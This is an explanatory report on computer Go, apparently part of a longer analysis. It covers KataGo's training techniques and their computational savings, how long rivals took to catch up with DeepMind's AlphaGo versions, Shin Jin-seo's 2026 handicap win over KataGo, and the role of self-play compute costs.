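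KataGo's solution is global pooling. At a few places in the network, a layer calculates the average and maximum of some of its features over the whole board, plus a version of the average adjusted for board size. The network then uses these numbers to adjust its features at every point. This lets a single layer pass on information about distant ko threats, who is ahead, or whether the game is still in the opening. The 20-block network used global pooling in three of its blocks and in the part that predicts moves.

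### Predicting the opponent's reply

For each training position, KataGo also learns to predict the opponent's next move. This extra training task is meant to help the network learn useful features, and the program never uses the prediction when it plays. Facebook's darkforest had done something similar when learning from human games.

Wu gave this prediction 15% of the weight of the main move prediction. The benefit seemed very small in his early informal tests, but in the later, more careful test, training without it took 1.3 times as much computation.

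### Why ownership teaches more than the winner

Suppose KataGo loses a game because it evaluated a group of 12 stones as safe and the opponent captured it. AlphaZero's training method would label the position only as a loss. The network would need many other games to learn whether the problem was this group, another group, or the endgame.

KataGo also predicts who will own each point on the board at the end of the game. The final position shows that the opponent owns those 12 points, so the network learns exactly where its prediction was wrong. The team in Taiwan that built the 41-komi value network had already used ownership prediction, but KataGo applied it to learning from self-play.

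The training loss includes this extra term:

ownership loss = −(1.5 / b²) × Σ [o log q + (1 − o) log(1 − q)]

The sum covers all b² points on the board, where b is the board's width, so a full-sized board has 361 points. For each point, o is 1 if the player to move ends up owning it and 0 if the opponent does, and q is the network's probability that the player to move will own it. A point with q = 0.9 contributes 2.30 to the sum before weighting if the opponent ends up owning it, but only 0.11 if the player to move does. The captured group therefore produces a strong correction, while the points the network judged correctly produce little.

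A game on a full-sized board provides 361 ownership results, one for each point, where AlphaZero had a single win or loss. Stones in the same group usually live or die together, so this is less than 361 times as much information, but even a few separate groups give the network much more information than the game's winner alone. Wu offered this explanation as an intuition, without formal evidence. His tests showed that predicting ownership and score made learning faster, but they didn't show that this was the reason.

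KataGo also predicts the probability of each possible final margin. It chooses moves mainly to win, but adds a smaller reward for a better score. Without that reward, a program that is winning easily may give away territory it could have kept, which makes the ownership results misleading. The reward also helps KataGo in handicap games because, when every move seems to lose, it can still look for moves that narrow the gap.

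### Giving the network some facts about Go

DeepMind removed the handcrafted inputs from AlphaGo Zero, but KataGo's network receives some facts that the program calculates from the rules. These inputs mark stones whose group has only one, two or three adjacent empty points, stones that cannot escape from a ladder, and groups that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row.

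With these inputs, the network doesn't need to discover such facts through millions of games. Ladders, for example, had been especially hard for ELF and Leela Zero. KataGo still used no human games, so it counts as zero training, but it relied on more knowledge of Go than AlphaZero did. Its developers call this approach "semi-zero".

### How much each technique saved

Wu measured the effect of each technique by training versions of KataGo for about two days, each with one technique removed. The table shows how much more self-play computation KataGo would have needed to reach a given strength without each technique.

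| Technique removed | Increase in computation |
|---|---|
| Varying the number of playouts | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts and pruned targets | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs | 1.55 times |

If the savings are independent, they multiply:

1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 × 1.65 × 1.55 ≈ 9.1

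The first four techniques could be useful in many other games, and account for a factor of about 3.6 in efficiency. Ownership, score and the Go-specific inputs account for a further factor of 2.6, so KataGo's efficiency came more from general improvements in self-play than from its knowledge of Go.

The total of 9.1 is uncertain because multiplying the savings from each technique would count some of the benefit twice if two techniques solve the same problem, and miss some if they work better together. Global pooling, forced playouts and varying the playouts had little effect early in the tests but more later. Wu suspected that their value would have kept growing after two days, so the savings over the full 19 days may have been larger.

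### How Wu compared the cost of different programs

Most of the computation in self-play goes into running the network. Wu estimated how many positions each program's networks had evaluated and adjusted for the networks' size with the formula used for the table of Leela Zero's networks. One evaluation by KataGo's 6-block network took about 1/24 as much computation as one by its 20-block network, and one by its 10-block network took 1/8 as much.

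This measure avoids comparing home computers with data centers. But it is only an estimate of computing time, because GPUs run some networks more efficiently than others. It also leaves out the computation for training the networks and for the shorter runs Wu used to test his ideas.

KataGo and ELF are fairly easy to compare because both used Nvidia V100 GPUs. KataGo's 19-day run took about 1.4 GPU-years, including the GPUs that trained and tested the networks. ELF's self-play alone would have taken about 88 GPU-years, a little over 60 times as much, if all 2,000 GPUs ran for the full 16 days. Wu estimated the ratio at roughly 50 on Jane Street's blog, and Eric Jang put it at 40 on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. KataGo clearly used far less computation, but the exact ratio depends on what one counts.

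The comparison with Leela Zero is much rougher. It understates the computation behind Leela Zero's strength because the program borrowed games from ELF and was tested at equal playouts. But early bugs also made Leela Zero use more computation than its method needed. Wu thought his chart favored Leela Zero overall but was a little unfair to the earliest part of its run.

Those bugs may explain part of a result from February 2019. Wu estimated that KataGo needed a thirtieth to a hundredth as much self-play as Leela Zero to reach moderate to strong amateur levels, but about a fifth as much to reach the highest level he could test.

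### The matches against ELF

Wu tested the final 20-block network in three matches of 400 games against ELF's final network, which ran in Leela Zero's search program. In one match, both sides used 1,600 playouts per move. In the other two, they had about equal time, and ELF used 16,000 playouts per move.

| Conditions | KataGo's wins | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts per move | 239 of 400 | 69 |
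| About 9 seconds per move | 246 of 400 | 81 |
| About 7.5 seconds per move | 254 of 400 | 96 |

Two equally strong programs would each win about 200 games, and a score of 239 or more would happen by luck less than once in 10,000 matches. KataGo was therefore slightly stronger than ELF under all of these conditions. Both networks had 20 blocks and 256 filters, so the result didn't depend on giving KataGo a larger one.

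Leela Zero's best networks were still stronger at equal playouts. KataGo's training history puts the June network around the level of Leela Zero's 40-block network number 200. By then Leela Zero had passed number 225.

### What explains the rest of the saving

If the six techniques saved a factor of 9.1, another factor of about 5.5 remains to be explained. Some of it comes from network size, since KataGo used smaller networks for the first seven and a half days, while ELF used a 20-block network for its whole run. If KataGo had played the same games with a 20-block network throughout, self-play would have taken about 1.6 times as much computation, by a rough calculation from the numbers of training positions.

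Wu's choice of settings probably explains more of the savings. The June run used mostly the same ideas as the February run but learned about twice as fast after bug fixes and better settings. Facebook also had less reason to save computation. It wanted to reproduce DeepMind's results, so it followed the published method closely and used 1,600 playouts on every turn. When Wu tested varying the number of playouts, he tried fixed limits no higher than 600, so the factor of 1.37 doesn't include whatever KataGo saved by running shorter searches than ELF.

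KataGo also changed several smaller parts of training. AlphaGo Zero always trained on the latest 500,000 games, but KataGo started with a small collection of recent positions and let it grow, so it quickly stopped learning from the nearly random early games. It also averaged the weights of several recent versions of the network. A new network had to win 100 of 200 short test games, which took less computation than AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test and was easier to pass. Wu didn't measure these changes separately, so we don't know how much of the remaining saving came from each.

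ELF played 20 million games, almost five times as many as KataGo, and used more than four times as many playouts per turn as KataGo's average of about 360. Together, these two differences make a factor of about 21. KataGo also saved computation by using smaller networks and by playing at least half of its games on smaller boards, from 9 by 9 to 18 by 18. The six techniques helped KataGo get strong with so few games and such short searches, so multiplying their savings by these would count some of the savings twice.

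Wu trained KataGo on several board sizes mainly so that one network could play on all of them. In his early tests, this seemed to speed up learning slightly at first, probably because tactics learned on small boards also work on large ones. Later in training, it seemed to make the program a little weaker on the full-sized board.

### From 28 GPUs to a public project

Wu's third major run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020, with some breaks. It used 28 GPUs for the first two weeks and about 46 for most of the rest. It surpassed the 19-day network's strength in 12 to 14 days. By the end, its 20-block network was 737 Elo points stronger than the one from June 2019, and its 40-block network was 1,011 points stronger at equal playouts.

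One of the larger improvements was to train the network more often on positions where the search chose very different moves from the network's first guess, according to KataGo's guide to its methods. Overall, this run learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as the June 2019 run. Some experiments with outside data in the last 40 days had mixed results. The large gains at the end came from lowering the learning rate.

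On 28 November 2020, the KataGo project opened its training to volunteers, continuing from where the third run ended. As with Leela Zero, volunteers' computers play games and upload them, though KataGo requires an account. By July 2026, 1,413 users had contributed 95 million training games, according to the project's website. A few people contributed much of the total, and the largest contributor had played about 11% of the games. In one week that month, only 30 users uploaded any games.

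KataGo was also useful for study because it showed players how many points a mistake had lost, while other strong programs estimated only the chance of winning after each move. An interview Lantz published in *Go Lives* linked this feature and KataGo's open code to people's willingness to donate computing power.

### Weaknesses that more ordinary games did not fix

KataGo learned mainly from games against itself, so it can misjudge shapes that rarely occur in them. In late 2019, Wu tested this with a problem that many players consider the hardest ever composed in Go, taken from a 1713 Japanese collection. KataGo and other programs missed many of its key moves. Wu then trained KataGo for another week on 28 GPUs, starting about 70% of the games from positions in the problem.

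The program rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, and suggested new ones. The best known human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo's moves seemed to let White win by 1 or 2. Wu warned on Jane Street's blog that the new solution might still be wrong. Later networks and human researchers have continued to refine it.

Researchers later found a more serious weakness involving groups of stones that form a loop. KataGo and nearly every other program they could test sometimes misjudged these groups, even when a group was about to live or win a capturing race. Wu told Go Magic that adding many examples to the training data had fixed most of these errors. But there are a huge number of possible variations, and nobody knows how to make a network judge all of them reliably.

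### Newer networks and transformers

The public project first moved to larger networks, reaching 60 blocks in January 2022. In early 2023 it introduced a new kind of block containing smaller blocks. A network with 18 of these was about as strong as the 60-block network but faster to run. A 28-block version followed in May 2024. It was slower, but tests suggested it was stronger even with the same total time.

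Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and an ordinary tree search may analyze that position several times. Since March 2022, KataGo's search has combined these branches and analyzed the position once, according to KataGo's release notes. How much this helps varies a lot with the hardware and settings.

Users trained some of the newest networks outside KataGo's main run. In April 2025, the project posted a network that some competitive users had trained privately with lower learning rates. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that it was probably as strong as the official networks or slightly stronger. The page also offers a six-block network by the user lionffen, which may match many of KataGo's old 10-block networks at equal playouts while running much faster. Another user, Friday9i, trained a network for boards larger than 19 by 19, and KataGo's software now supports boards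 up to 50 by 50.

In March 2026, a contributor called hzy, sponsored by the company ZhiziGo, released a strong 28-block network. It was trained mostly on KataGo's public games, with a different method of updating the weights. A 40-block network with 768 filters followed in April, and the project began using it to produce new training games. In July, the 40-block network was still the strongest that KataGo had rated with confidence.

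That summer, KataGo released networks based on transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reported that the company's game-analysis service had switched to the strongest of them. At the same number of playouts and almost the same speed, the new network gave significantly stronger analysis and made fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

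## How long was the lag?

The lag was between 6 and 41 months, depending on which DeepMind result it is measured from and what counts as catching up. The simplest starting point is AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016. Tencent's Fine Art was beating champions online 11 months later, and programs that anyone could download were beating professionals after about two years. No rival ever played AlphaGo, so any date for catching up with its later versions depends on indirect evidence.

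### When to start and stop the clock

DeepMind kept the Fan Hui result quiet until it published the method nearly four months later. But it showed AlphaGo Lee to the public 19 months before explaining how it worked, and Master more than nine months before. AlphaGo Zero appeared together with its paper, though DeepMind must have had it working for some time before that.

The best way to measure DeepMind's lead is to count from the date it had a result, but that date is clear only for the Fan Hui match. Rivals learned what was possible when a public match took place, and they could start copying the method when a paper came out.

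Measuring the lag from publication can give a negative number. Fine Art was winning about 90% of its online games against champions by February 2017, eight months before DeepMind published its description of AlphaGo Lee. If that record counts as matching AlphaGo Lee, the lag is minus eight months.

The lag can be said to end when a rival beats top professionals in even games, beats them after giving them handicap stones, or equals a particular version of AlphaGo. A stricter definition also requires that anyone can use the program, which rules out Fine Art.

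The evidence for the start of a lag may also differ in quality from the evidence for its end. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in an official match for a $1 million prize (Brueck, 2016), whereas Fine Art's 90% win rate came from fast games with little at stake.

### The lag for each rival

This table shows each program's lag from the end of the Lee Sedol match and from the paper it followed. Fine Art and DeepZenGo followed the January 2016 paper, and most of the others followed the AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017. Golaxy kept AlphaGo's general structure and could have drawn on both papers, so the table gives its lag from each.

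| Program | What it had done, and when | Months after the Lee Sedol match | Months after the paper | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine Art | Won about 90% of online games against champions, from 14 February 2017 | 11 | 13 | No |
| DeepZenGo | Roughly level with top professionals in official games, March 2017 | 12 | 14 | No |
| Leela Zero | Beat the professional Hajin Lee, 15 March 2018 | 24 | 5 | Yes |
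| Golaxy | Beat Ke Jie in an official game, 27 April 2018 | 25 | 6 or 27 | No |
| ELF OpenGo | Won 14 of 14 games against top professionals, by 2 May 2018 | 26 | 6 | Yes |
| PhoenixGo | Released after more than 200 online wins in a row, 11 May 2018 | 26 | 7 | Yes |
| Minigo | Finished the run that beat every professional who tried it, 1 August 2018 | 29 | 9 | Yes |
| KataGo | Released after beating ELF OpenGo, 18 June 2019 | 39 | 20 | Yes |

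The Lee Sedol column shows how long after that match each program appeared. It is a poor measure of how fast the later teams worked because it can include time before they started. David Wu, for example, started KataGo about two years after the match.

The next table shows when a rival matched each DeepMind result. Where two dates are defensible, it gives both. Each lag starts when DeepMind made the result public.

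| DeepMind result | Rival | Evidence of a match | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, January 2016 | Fine Art, November 2016 | Five wins in six games against Park Junghwan | 10 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | Fine Art, February 2017 | About 90% of online games against champions | 11 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 14 wins in slow games, with public weights | 26 |
| Master, January 2017 | Fine Art, January 2018 | 30 wins in 34 games when giving two stones | 12 |
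| Master, January 2017 | KataGo, June 2020 | Estimates that it had passed AlphaGo Zero | 41 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, February 2019 | Its developers' judgment | 16 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, October 2017 | KataGo, June 2020 | Wu's judgment and a rough calculation | 32 |

The shortest well-supported lag is the six months from the AlphaGo Zero paper to ELF's 14 wins. (Leela Zero's five months depends on a single game.) That was enough time for a well-equipped team to beat professionals using a published method, but the wins don't show that ELF had matched AlphaGo Zero, which was far stronger than the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol.

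The longest lag is the 41 months from Master's online wins to KataGo's network of June 2020. This is an upper limit, since KataGo or another program could have passed Master earlier without anyone being able to tell. Fine Art's handicap games suggest that it had passed Master by January 2018.

Fine Art took roughly one to two years to match AlphaGo Lee and Master, and public programs took about as long to match the smaller AlphaGo Zero. The first public programs that could beat top professionals took slightly longer to appear. Matching the 40-block AlphaGo Zero clearly took longer than two years, unless a private program did it without anyone outside knowing.

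### Why no rival could play AlphaGo

After AlphaGo retired in May 2017, outsiders had only the records of its games, because DeepMind never released the weights. Its only serious rivals before then were Fine Art and DeepZenGo. Both played in the UEC Cup that March, but DeepMind did not enter AlphaGo.

Elo ratings can't replace the missing games, because they measure only differences in strength between players. Ratings from two tournaments can be compared only if some players took part in both, and DeepMind's internal tournament had no program in common with Wu's tests of KataGo.

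Crazy Stone is too weak to connect the two scales, although it was rated 1,929 in DeepMind's tournament and someone could play KataGo against the same version today. AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,256 points higher, so it should lose to Crazy Stone about once in 140 million games. A program 500 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero would also win every game that anyone had time to play, so the results couldn't distinguish the two.

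Games against humans are not much better for comparing the programs. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol implies a lead of about 240 Elo points, but with only five games, AlphaGo could have been anywhere from 160 points weaker than him to 900 points stronger. Master won 60 straight games, so it was probably at least 500 points stronger than its opponents on average, but those wins set no upper limit.

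### How close the rivals came

Fine Art's handicap games are the best evidence of how strong the closed programs were. In January 2018, Fine Art won 88% of its games against professionals while giving them two stones. AlphaGo's public games against professionals were all even. A program with Fine Art's handicap record should win nearly every even game, as the Master version of AlphaGo had. However, both records came from fast online games, and Tencent kept Fine Art's hardware secret.

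For KataGo, there is the opinion of its author. In 2020, Wu thought it very likely that KataGo was much stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and likely that it was stronger than AlphaGo Zero too. Wu knew KataGo better than anyone, but he couldn't play AlphaGo Zero either. A rough calculation from published results supports him:

1. The 20-block AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, by 100 games to 0. Even a program 600 points stronger than its opponent would manage that score only about 5% of the time, so the 20-block version probably deserved a rating of at least 4,340 or so.
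2. DeepMind rated the 40-block version at 5,185, so its lead over the 20-block version was probably no more than about 840 points.
3. Facebook's team considered ELF's final network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks.
4. KataGo's June 2019 network was 69 points stronger than ELF's, and its 40-block network of June 2020 was another 1,011 points stronger. That puts KataGo about 1,080 points above ELF.
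5. If ELF equaled the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, KataGo was therefore at least 240 points stronger than the 40-block version.

Facebook's judgment in the third step is the weakest part, because nobody could test it. If DeepMind's 20-block network could have beaten ELF four games out of five, KataGo's lead would disappear.

The choice of network matters as much. KataGo's 20-block network gained only 737 points over the same year, and with that figure in the fourth step, KataGo and the 40-block AlphaGo Zero come out about equal. These gains were measured in games with equal playouts, so the larger, slower network would lose some of its advantage at equal thinking time.

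The programs also searched for different lengths of time. DeepMind's tournament gave AlphaGo Zero five seconds per move, about 12 times as long as it took to run 1,600 playouts, the number Wu used to compare KataGo with ELF. Rating gaps measured with short searches may not hold for long ones. KataGo had probably matched AlphaGo Zero by mid-2020, but the size of its lead is unknown.

The same calculation gives more confidence that ELF had caught up with AlphaGo Lee by the time of ELF's release. The ELF prototype of May 2018 was about 150 points weaker than the final network. If the final network was comparable to the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, the prototype was still about 450 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Facebook could therefore have overestimated the final network by several hundred points without changing this conclusion.

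### What hardware and thinking time change

AlphaGo's strength depended on the hardware it ran on. In January 2016, it was rated 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on many, a gap large enough for the bigger system to win about 81% of games against the smaller one. Any claim that a rival had matched AlphaGo therefore needs to state the hardware and the time per move.

This affects most of the lags in the tables. ELF, for example, beat professionals with far less hardware than AlphaGo Lee used, but its long thinking time made up for some of the difference.

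Whether Leela Zero had passed ELF by mid-2019 also depended on whether the two programs had equal playouts or equal time. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2020), a paper on network designs, describes the latest Leela Zero versions as stronger than ELF without specifying either condition.

Analyzing AlphaGo's published games avoids the problem of finding an opponent. Anyone can run KataGo on the games from the Lee Sedol match, or on those between AlphaGo Zero and Master, to estimate how many points each move lost. A low average loss would suggest strong play.

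This works well for finding large mistakes but poorly for comparing programs of similar strength. AlphaGo gave away points when it was safely ahead, and KataGo would count these as losses even if the moves made a win more certain. It would also mark down a good move if its search missed the move's benefits. To judge AlphaGo Zero reliably, KataGo would have to be the stronger program, which is what the analysis is supposed to establish.

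### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

Ten years after the Lee Sedol match, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. He had two handicap stones in every game, and KataGo received half a point of komi. He lost badly on 17 July, then won by 4.5 points on 19 July and by 11.5 points on 21 July (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). His first win made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

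The result doesn't mean that Shin could beat KataGo without the stones. They were worth about 17 or 18 points, so he could win by losing fewer than that over the whole game. In the last game he gave up about 7. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, noted that this seems to imply Shin could have kept an even game close, but Morse didn't believe it. Shin deliberately gave up a few points to keep the position simple, which a player who starts far ahead can do, but in an even game he would have had no points to spare.

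Shin said, "It is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point," as quoted in Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*.

The time limits favored Shin. He had five hours per game plus 30 seconds per move in overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't compute during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The only specific account of the hardware, DoNews' automatically generated news item *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, mentions four RTX 3090 graphics cards. These cards came out in 2020, so if the item is right, KataGo had much less computing power than the organizers could have given it.

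Thinking time had made a similar difference in practice games. In *Can't stop AI in Go*, Kim quotes a player who lost to an AI program even with a two-stone handicap, but barely won when the program had 20 seconds per move and he had no time limit.

KataGo may also have played less aggressively than it could have. It has a handicap mode, trained on games where one side had more playouts, in which it plays toward difficult positions where a weaker opponent is likely to go wrong. Morse understood that the organizers had turned some of these settings down, but a strange opening move in the first game made him suspect that the mode was on.

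Morse estimated that Fine Art wins about 90% of its online games against professionals when it gives them two stones and each side has a minute per move, and slightly fewer against the very best. If Shin had a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time. His own strength, the slower games and KataGo's settings probably all raised his chances, but three games are too few to tell how much each contributed. The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year and may strengthen KataGo's settings, which would help to separate these effects.

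Shin had also learned from the program he was playing. In the second game, he chose a long, complicated opening sequence that filled a corner and left less of the board to fight over. Morse said KataGo had treated it as a difficult fight, but Shin had already memorized the answers from KataGo's analysis. Morse considers him the strongest human player in history. A program therefore has to beat stronger human play to count as "superhuman" than it did in 2016, partly because people now learn from these programs.

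### What "superhuman" leaves out

A superhuman Go program is one that would beat the best human player in most even games. KataGo is still superhuman by that definition. Shin's win shows that the best human needs a head start of roughly two stones to make a slow game competitive, which may seem small given the huge Elo gaps between programs.

One reason is that the best players are already close to perfect play. Morse believes KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfection. If Shin is about two stones behind KataGo, he is only about three stones from perfection. AlphaGo Lee was probably somewhere near his level, yet AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points higher. At the 230 Elo points per rank that DeepMind used for amateurs, that gap would be more than six stones. Only about three stones separate Shin from perfect play, so a stone near the top must be worth at least twice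 as many Elo points as it is among amateurs. A program can win 100 games out of 100 against another while playing only a little better on each move.

A superhuman program can still have weaknesses. Strong Go programs have lost to opponents trained specially to beat them. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, had already won 14 of 15 games against it with some help.

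## How much of the lag came from the cost of self-play?

The computation required for self-play explains most of the time volunteers needed to match AlphaGo Zero's method, but little of the time large companies needed. Facebook's program beat top professionals six months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, and its later full training run took only 16 days. Computation explains even less of the lag behind the 2016 AlphaGo, which used a kind of self-play that required much less of it. By 2019, KataGo needed only about a fiftieth of the computation Facebook had used.

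### Why playing the games costs more than learning from them

AlphaGo Zero ran its network 1,600 times to choose each move in a training game. A game of 200 moves therefore took 320,000 evaluations, and the 4.9 million games of the three-day run took about 1.6 trillion. Training the network on those games used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion positions. Learning from a position takes roughly three times as much computation as evaluating one, so playing the games took several hundred times as much computation as learning from them.

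A group can't save much computing by playing fewer games and training on them for longer. Facebook's machines played about 13 new games for every training batch, and Tian and colleagues found that the network learned less well when this number fell well below 10, probably because it began to memorize the games. AlphaGo Zero played only about 7 per batch, but it also used the rotations and reflections of every position.

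### Pascutto's 1,700 years

Pascutto based his estimate on the speed of his graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti, which took 93 seconds to run the 40-block network on 2,000 batches of eight positions. A move with 1,600 playouts needs 200 of these batches, or 9.3 seconds. He guessed that an average game lasted 200 moves:

9.3 seconds × 200 moves × 29 million games ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

Pascutto had first calculated seven years by multiplying the paper's 64 GPUs by 40 days. But those GPUs only trained the network, and DeepMind had not published how many chips played the games. He asked the mailing list whether he had missed a factor of 100. One reply pointed him to an outside estimate that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, which he thought made much more sense.

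The same calculation gives 290 years for the 4.9 million games of the three-day run. But that run used a 20-block network, which needs about half as much computation per position, so 145 years is a better estimate. Tian's much lower figure of 15.5 years is exactly the time needed for games of 250 moves at 0.4 seconds per move, so he seems to have used the speed of DeepMind's hardware rather than a GPU's.

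Facebook's V100 data-center chips played about one move per second with a 20-block network. The table's figures are based on Pascutto's and Facebook's speeds, games of 200 moves, and the assumption that a 40-block network takes twice as long as a 20-block one.

| AlphaGo Zero run | Network | One GTX 1080 Ti, batches of 8 | One V100, ELF's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million games | 20 blocks | 145 years | 31 years |
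| 29 million games | 40 blocks | 1,700 years | 370 years |

Faster chips and better batching therefore cut the time by a factor of four to five. The real figures may be somewhat lower, because programs resign lost games early. ELF played 20 million games in about 88 GPU-years, and at that rate 4.9 million games would take 21 GPU-years.

### What the full runs cost

The next table compares the main published runs. Its rental costs are based on $3 per hour for a V100, roughly what Amazon charged in 2018, or about $26,000 per GPU-year.

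| Run | Self-play hardware and time | Total | Rough rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, preprint | 5,000 TPUs for 34 hours | 19 TPU-years | $0.5–1.3 million |
| AlphaZero, Wu's count | 5,000 TPUs for "several days" | 41 TPU-years | $1.1–2.7 million |
| AlphaZero, journal article | 5,000 TPUs for 13 days | 178 TPU-years | $4.7–12 million |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years | $1.9 million |
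| KataGo, June 2019 | About 27 GPUs for 19 days, including training | 1.4 GPU-years | $37,000 |

Wu's figure for ELF is below 88 GPU-years because he counted the run only up to the network that Facebook released. His figure for AlphaZero equals 5,000 chips running for three days, but neither the preprint by Silver and colleagues nor the journal article gives that time for Go. Wu may have used the length of AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. The times in the preprint and the article differ by a factor of nine, so AlphaZero could have used either much less or much more computation than ELF.

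A TPU-year and a GPU-year are also different amounts of work. Google did not rent out the first-generation TPUs that played AlphaZero's games, so the table converts them to V100s. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) described one of these TPUs as roughly as fast at running a network as a Titan V, a close relative of the V100. But AlphaGo Zero's published speed was 2.5 moves per second, while ELF's was one move per second. The lower cost in each range counts a TPU as one V100, and the higher cost counts it as 2.5. Tian and colleagues also cited a benchmark in which one TPU matched eight V100s, but it measured training speed, and first-generation TPUs could not train networks.

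These figures each cover one successful run and leave out salaries, failed runs and preliminary experiments. A company that owns its chips pays less than the rental price. The figures also leave out AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, which would have cost about $10 million on rented V100s at ELF's speed. In the mailing-list discussion, Pascutto mentioned a figure of $25 million from Hassabis but did not say what it covered.

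A rival that only wanted to match AlphaGo Lee could have stopped much earlier. AlphaZero needed 8 or 30 hours to pass that level, which comes to about 5 or 17 TPU-years. With the same conversion, renting the hardware would have cost between $120,000 and $1.1 million. A large company could easily have afforded this, but a hobbyist could not, and few university groups could have paid for several attempts.

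### Evidence that computing power set the pace

Leela Zero and ELF provide the best comparison, because both teams followed DeepMind's papers closely but had very different amounts of hardware. Pascutto estimated that Leela Zero's volunteers supplied the equivalent of 50 to 100 high-end graphics cards. If those cards had been as fast as V100s, they would have needed 9 to 18 months to match the 74 GPU-years of computation that went into ELF. Leela Zero took about 18 months to pass ELF at equal playouts.

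The close match is partly luck. The volunteers' GPUs were slower than V100s, but Leela Zero saved computation by starting with small networks and later learned from ELF's games. Still, the difference in hardware is large enough to explain why the volunteers took so much longer, even if they understood the method just as well.

A group can also test fewer ideas when each training run needs a lot of computing power. The AlphaGo Zero paper left out the constant that controls how much the search explores, so Tian and colleagues trained shortened versions of ELF with three different values and found that 1.5 worked best. Leela Zero's volunteers could not have repeated months of training to make the same comparison. Even Wu, who had dozens of GPUs, mostly guessed how much weight to give KataGo's extra training tasks, because he could do only a few test runs. A group with more hardware can find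 a missing setting by experiment, so some of the delay that seems to come from DeepMind's secrecy also came from rivals' limited computing power.

The years before AlphaGo fit this explanation too. Tanksley and Wunsch traced several of its main ideas to earlier research, including self-play (1997) and a neural network that narrowed down the moves to consider (1999). They noted that nobody had scaled these systems up to anywhere near AlphaGo's level. Wunsch co-wrote both of those early papers, so he had some reason to stress scale over new ideas. Scaling up also took engineers and better network designs, so the history doesn't show that hardware alone was missing.

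KataGo's methods reduced the computation needed to reach a given strength, but its developers still used far more computing power to keep improving it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's 19-day run at 513 V100 GPU-days and the training behind its latest networks at the time at more than 15,000, about 29 times as much.

### Evidence that it did not

Computing took up only a small part of Facebook's six months. The later full run took nine days to match the prototype that had beaten professionals, though the prototype's own training may have taken longer because the team kept changing the code. The project did not start until 2018, and the team then had to build a system for 2,000 GPUs and find its bugs. More chips would have sped up only part of this work.

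Minigo's developers had about 600 TPUs by July 2018, but that hardware alone was not enough for their program to catch up with ELF. It caught up only after they changed how the search valued untried moves.

The cost of self-play is an even weaker explanation for the lag behind the 2016 AlphaGo. The 30 million games used to train that program's value network involved no search, so each move took a single 3-millisecond evaluation. At 200 moves per game, one GPU could play them all in about seven months, and 100 GPUs in just over two days. A university group in Taiwan had played as many games by May 2017.

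Fine Art's team followed the 2016 method, so the basic self-play can't explain most of the 11 months the team took to match AlphaGo Lee. Tencent may have spent much more on its improved self-play games. Liu Yongsheng's statement that Fine Art used less hardware than DeepMind doesn't rule this out, because it covered only the machines that chose moves during a game.

A rival can also make up for a weaker network by searching longer. In tests by Tian and colleagues, doubling the number of playouts made ELF about 200 Elo points stronger. Against the South Korean professionals, ELF ran 80,000 playouts per move, 50 times as many as in training. The total gain is hard to calculate because each doubling helped less in longer searches when ELF played Black, but it was probably at least several hundred points. Beating a human in a slow game therefore took less training than matching AlphaGo Zero on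 equal terms.

KataGo is the strongest evidence that rivals could replace hardware with better methods, but other programs did so too. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, also built Crazy Zero, which learned Go and several other games from scratch. According to Cazenave, it reached a superhuman level at Go on limited hardware by evaluating positions in large batches and learning to predict territory, which KataGo also does. Golaxy's developer reported success with a few dozen GPUs, and his program also had a network for territory.

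### Could anyone have known these methods in 2017?

Rivals could have read about three of KataGo's six main techniques before the AlphaGo Zero paper came out. Facebook's darkforest had predicted the opponent's reply, the team in Taiwan had predicted who would own each point, and DeepMind had given the first AlphaGo facts about ladders and captures. If the savings in Wu's tests are independent, these three techniques together cut the computation needed by a factor of about 3.3.

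Global pooling, which lets KataGo's network use information from the whole board, is a borderline case. Wu compared it to an image-recognition design that Hu and colleagues published in 2018. Including global pooling raises the factor to 5.3. Only the two changes to the search seem to have been new: varying the number of playouts and forcing the program to explore unlikely moves. They account for a factor of about 1.7.

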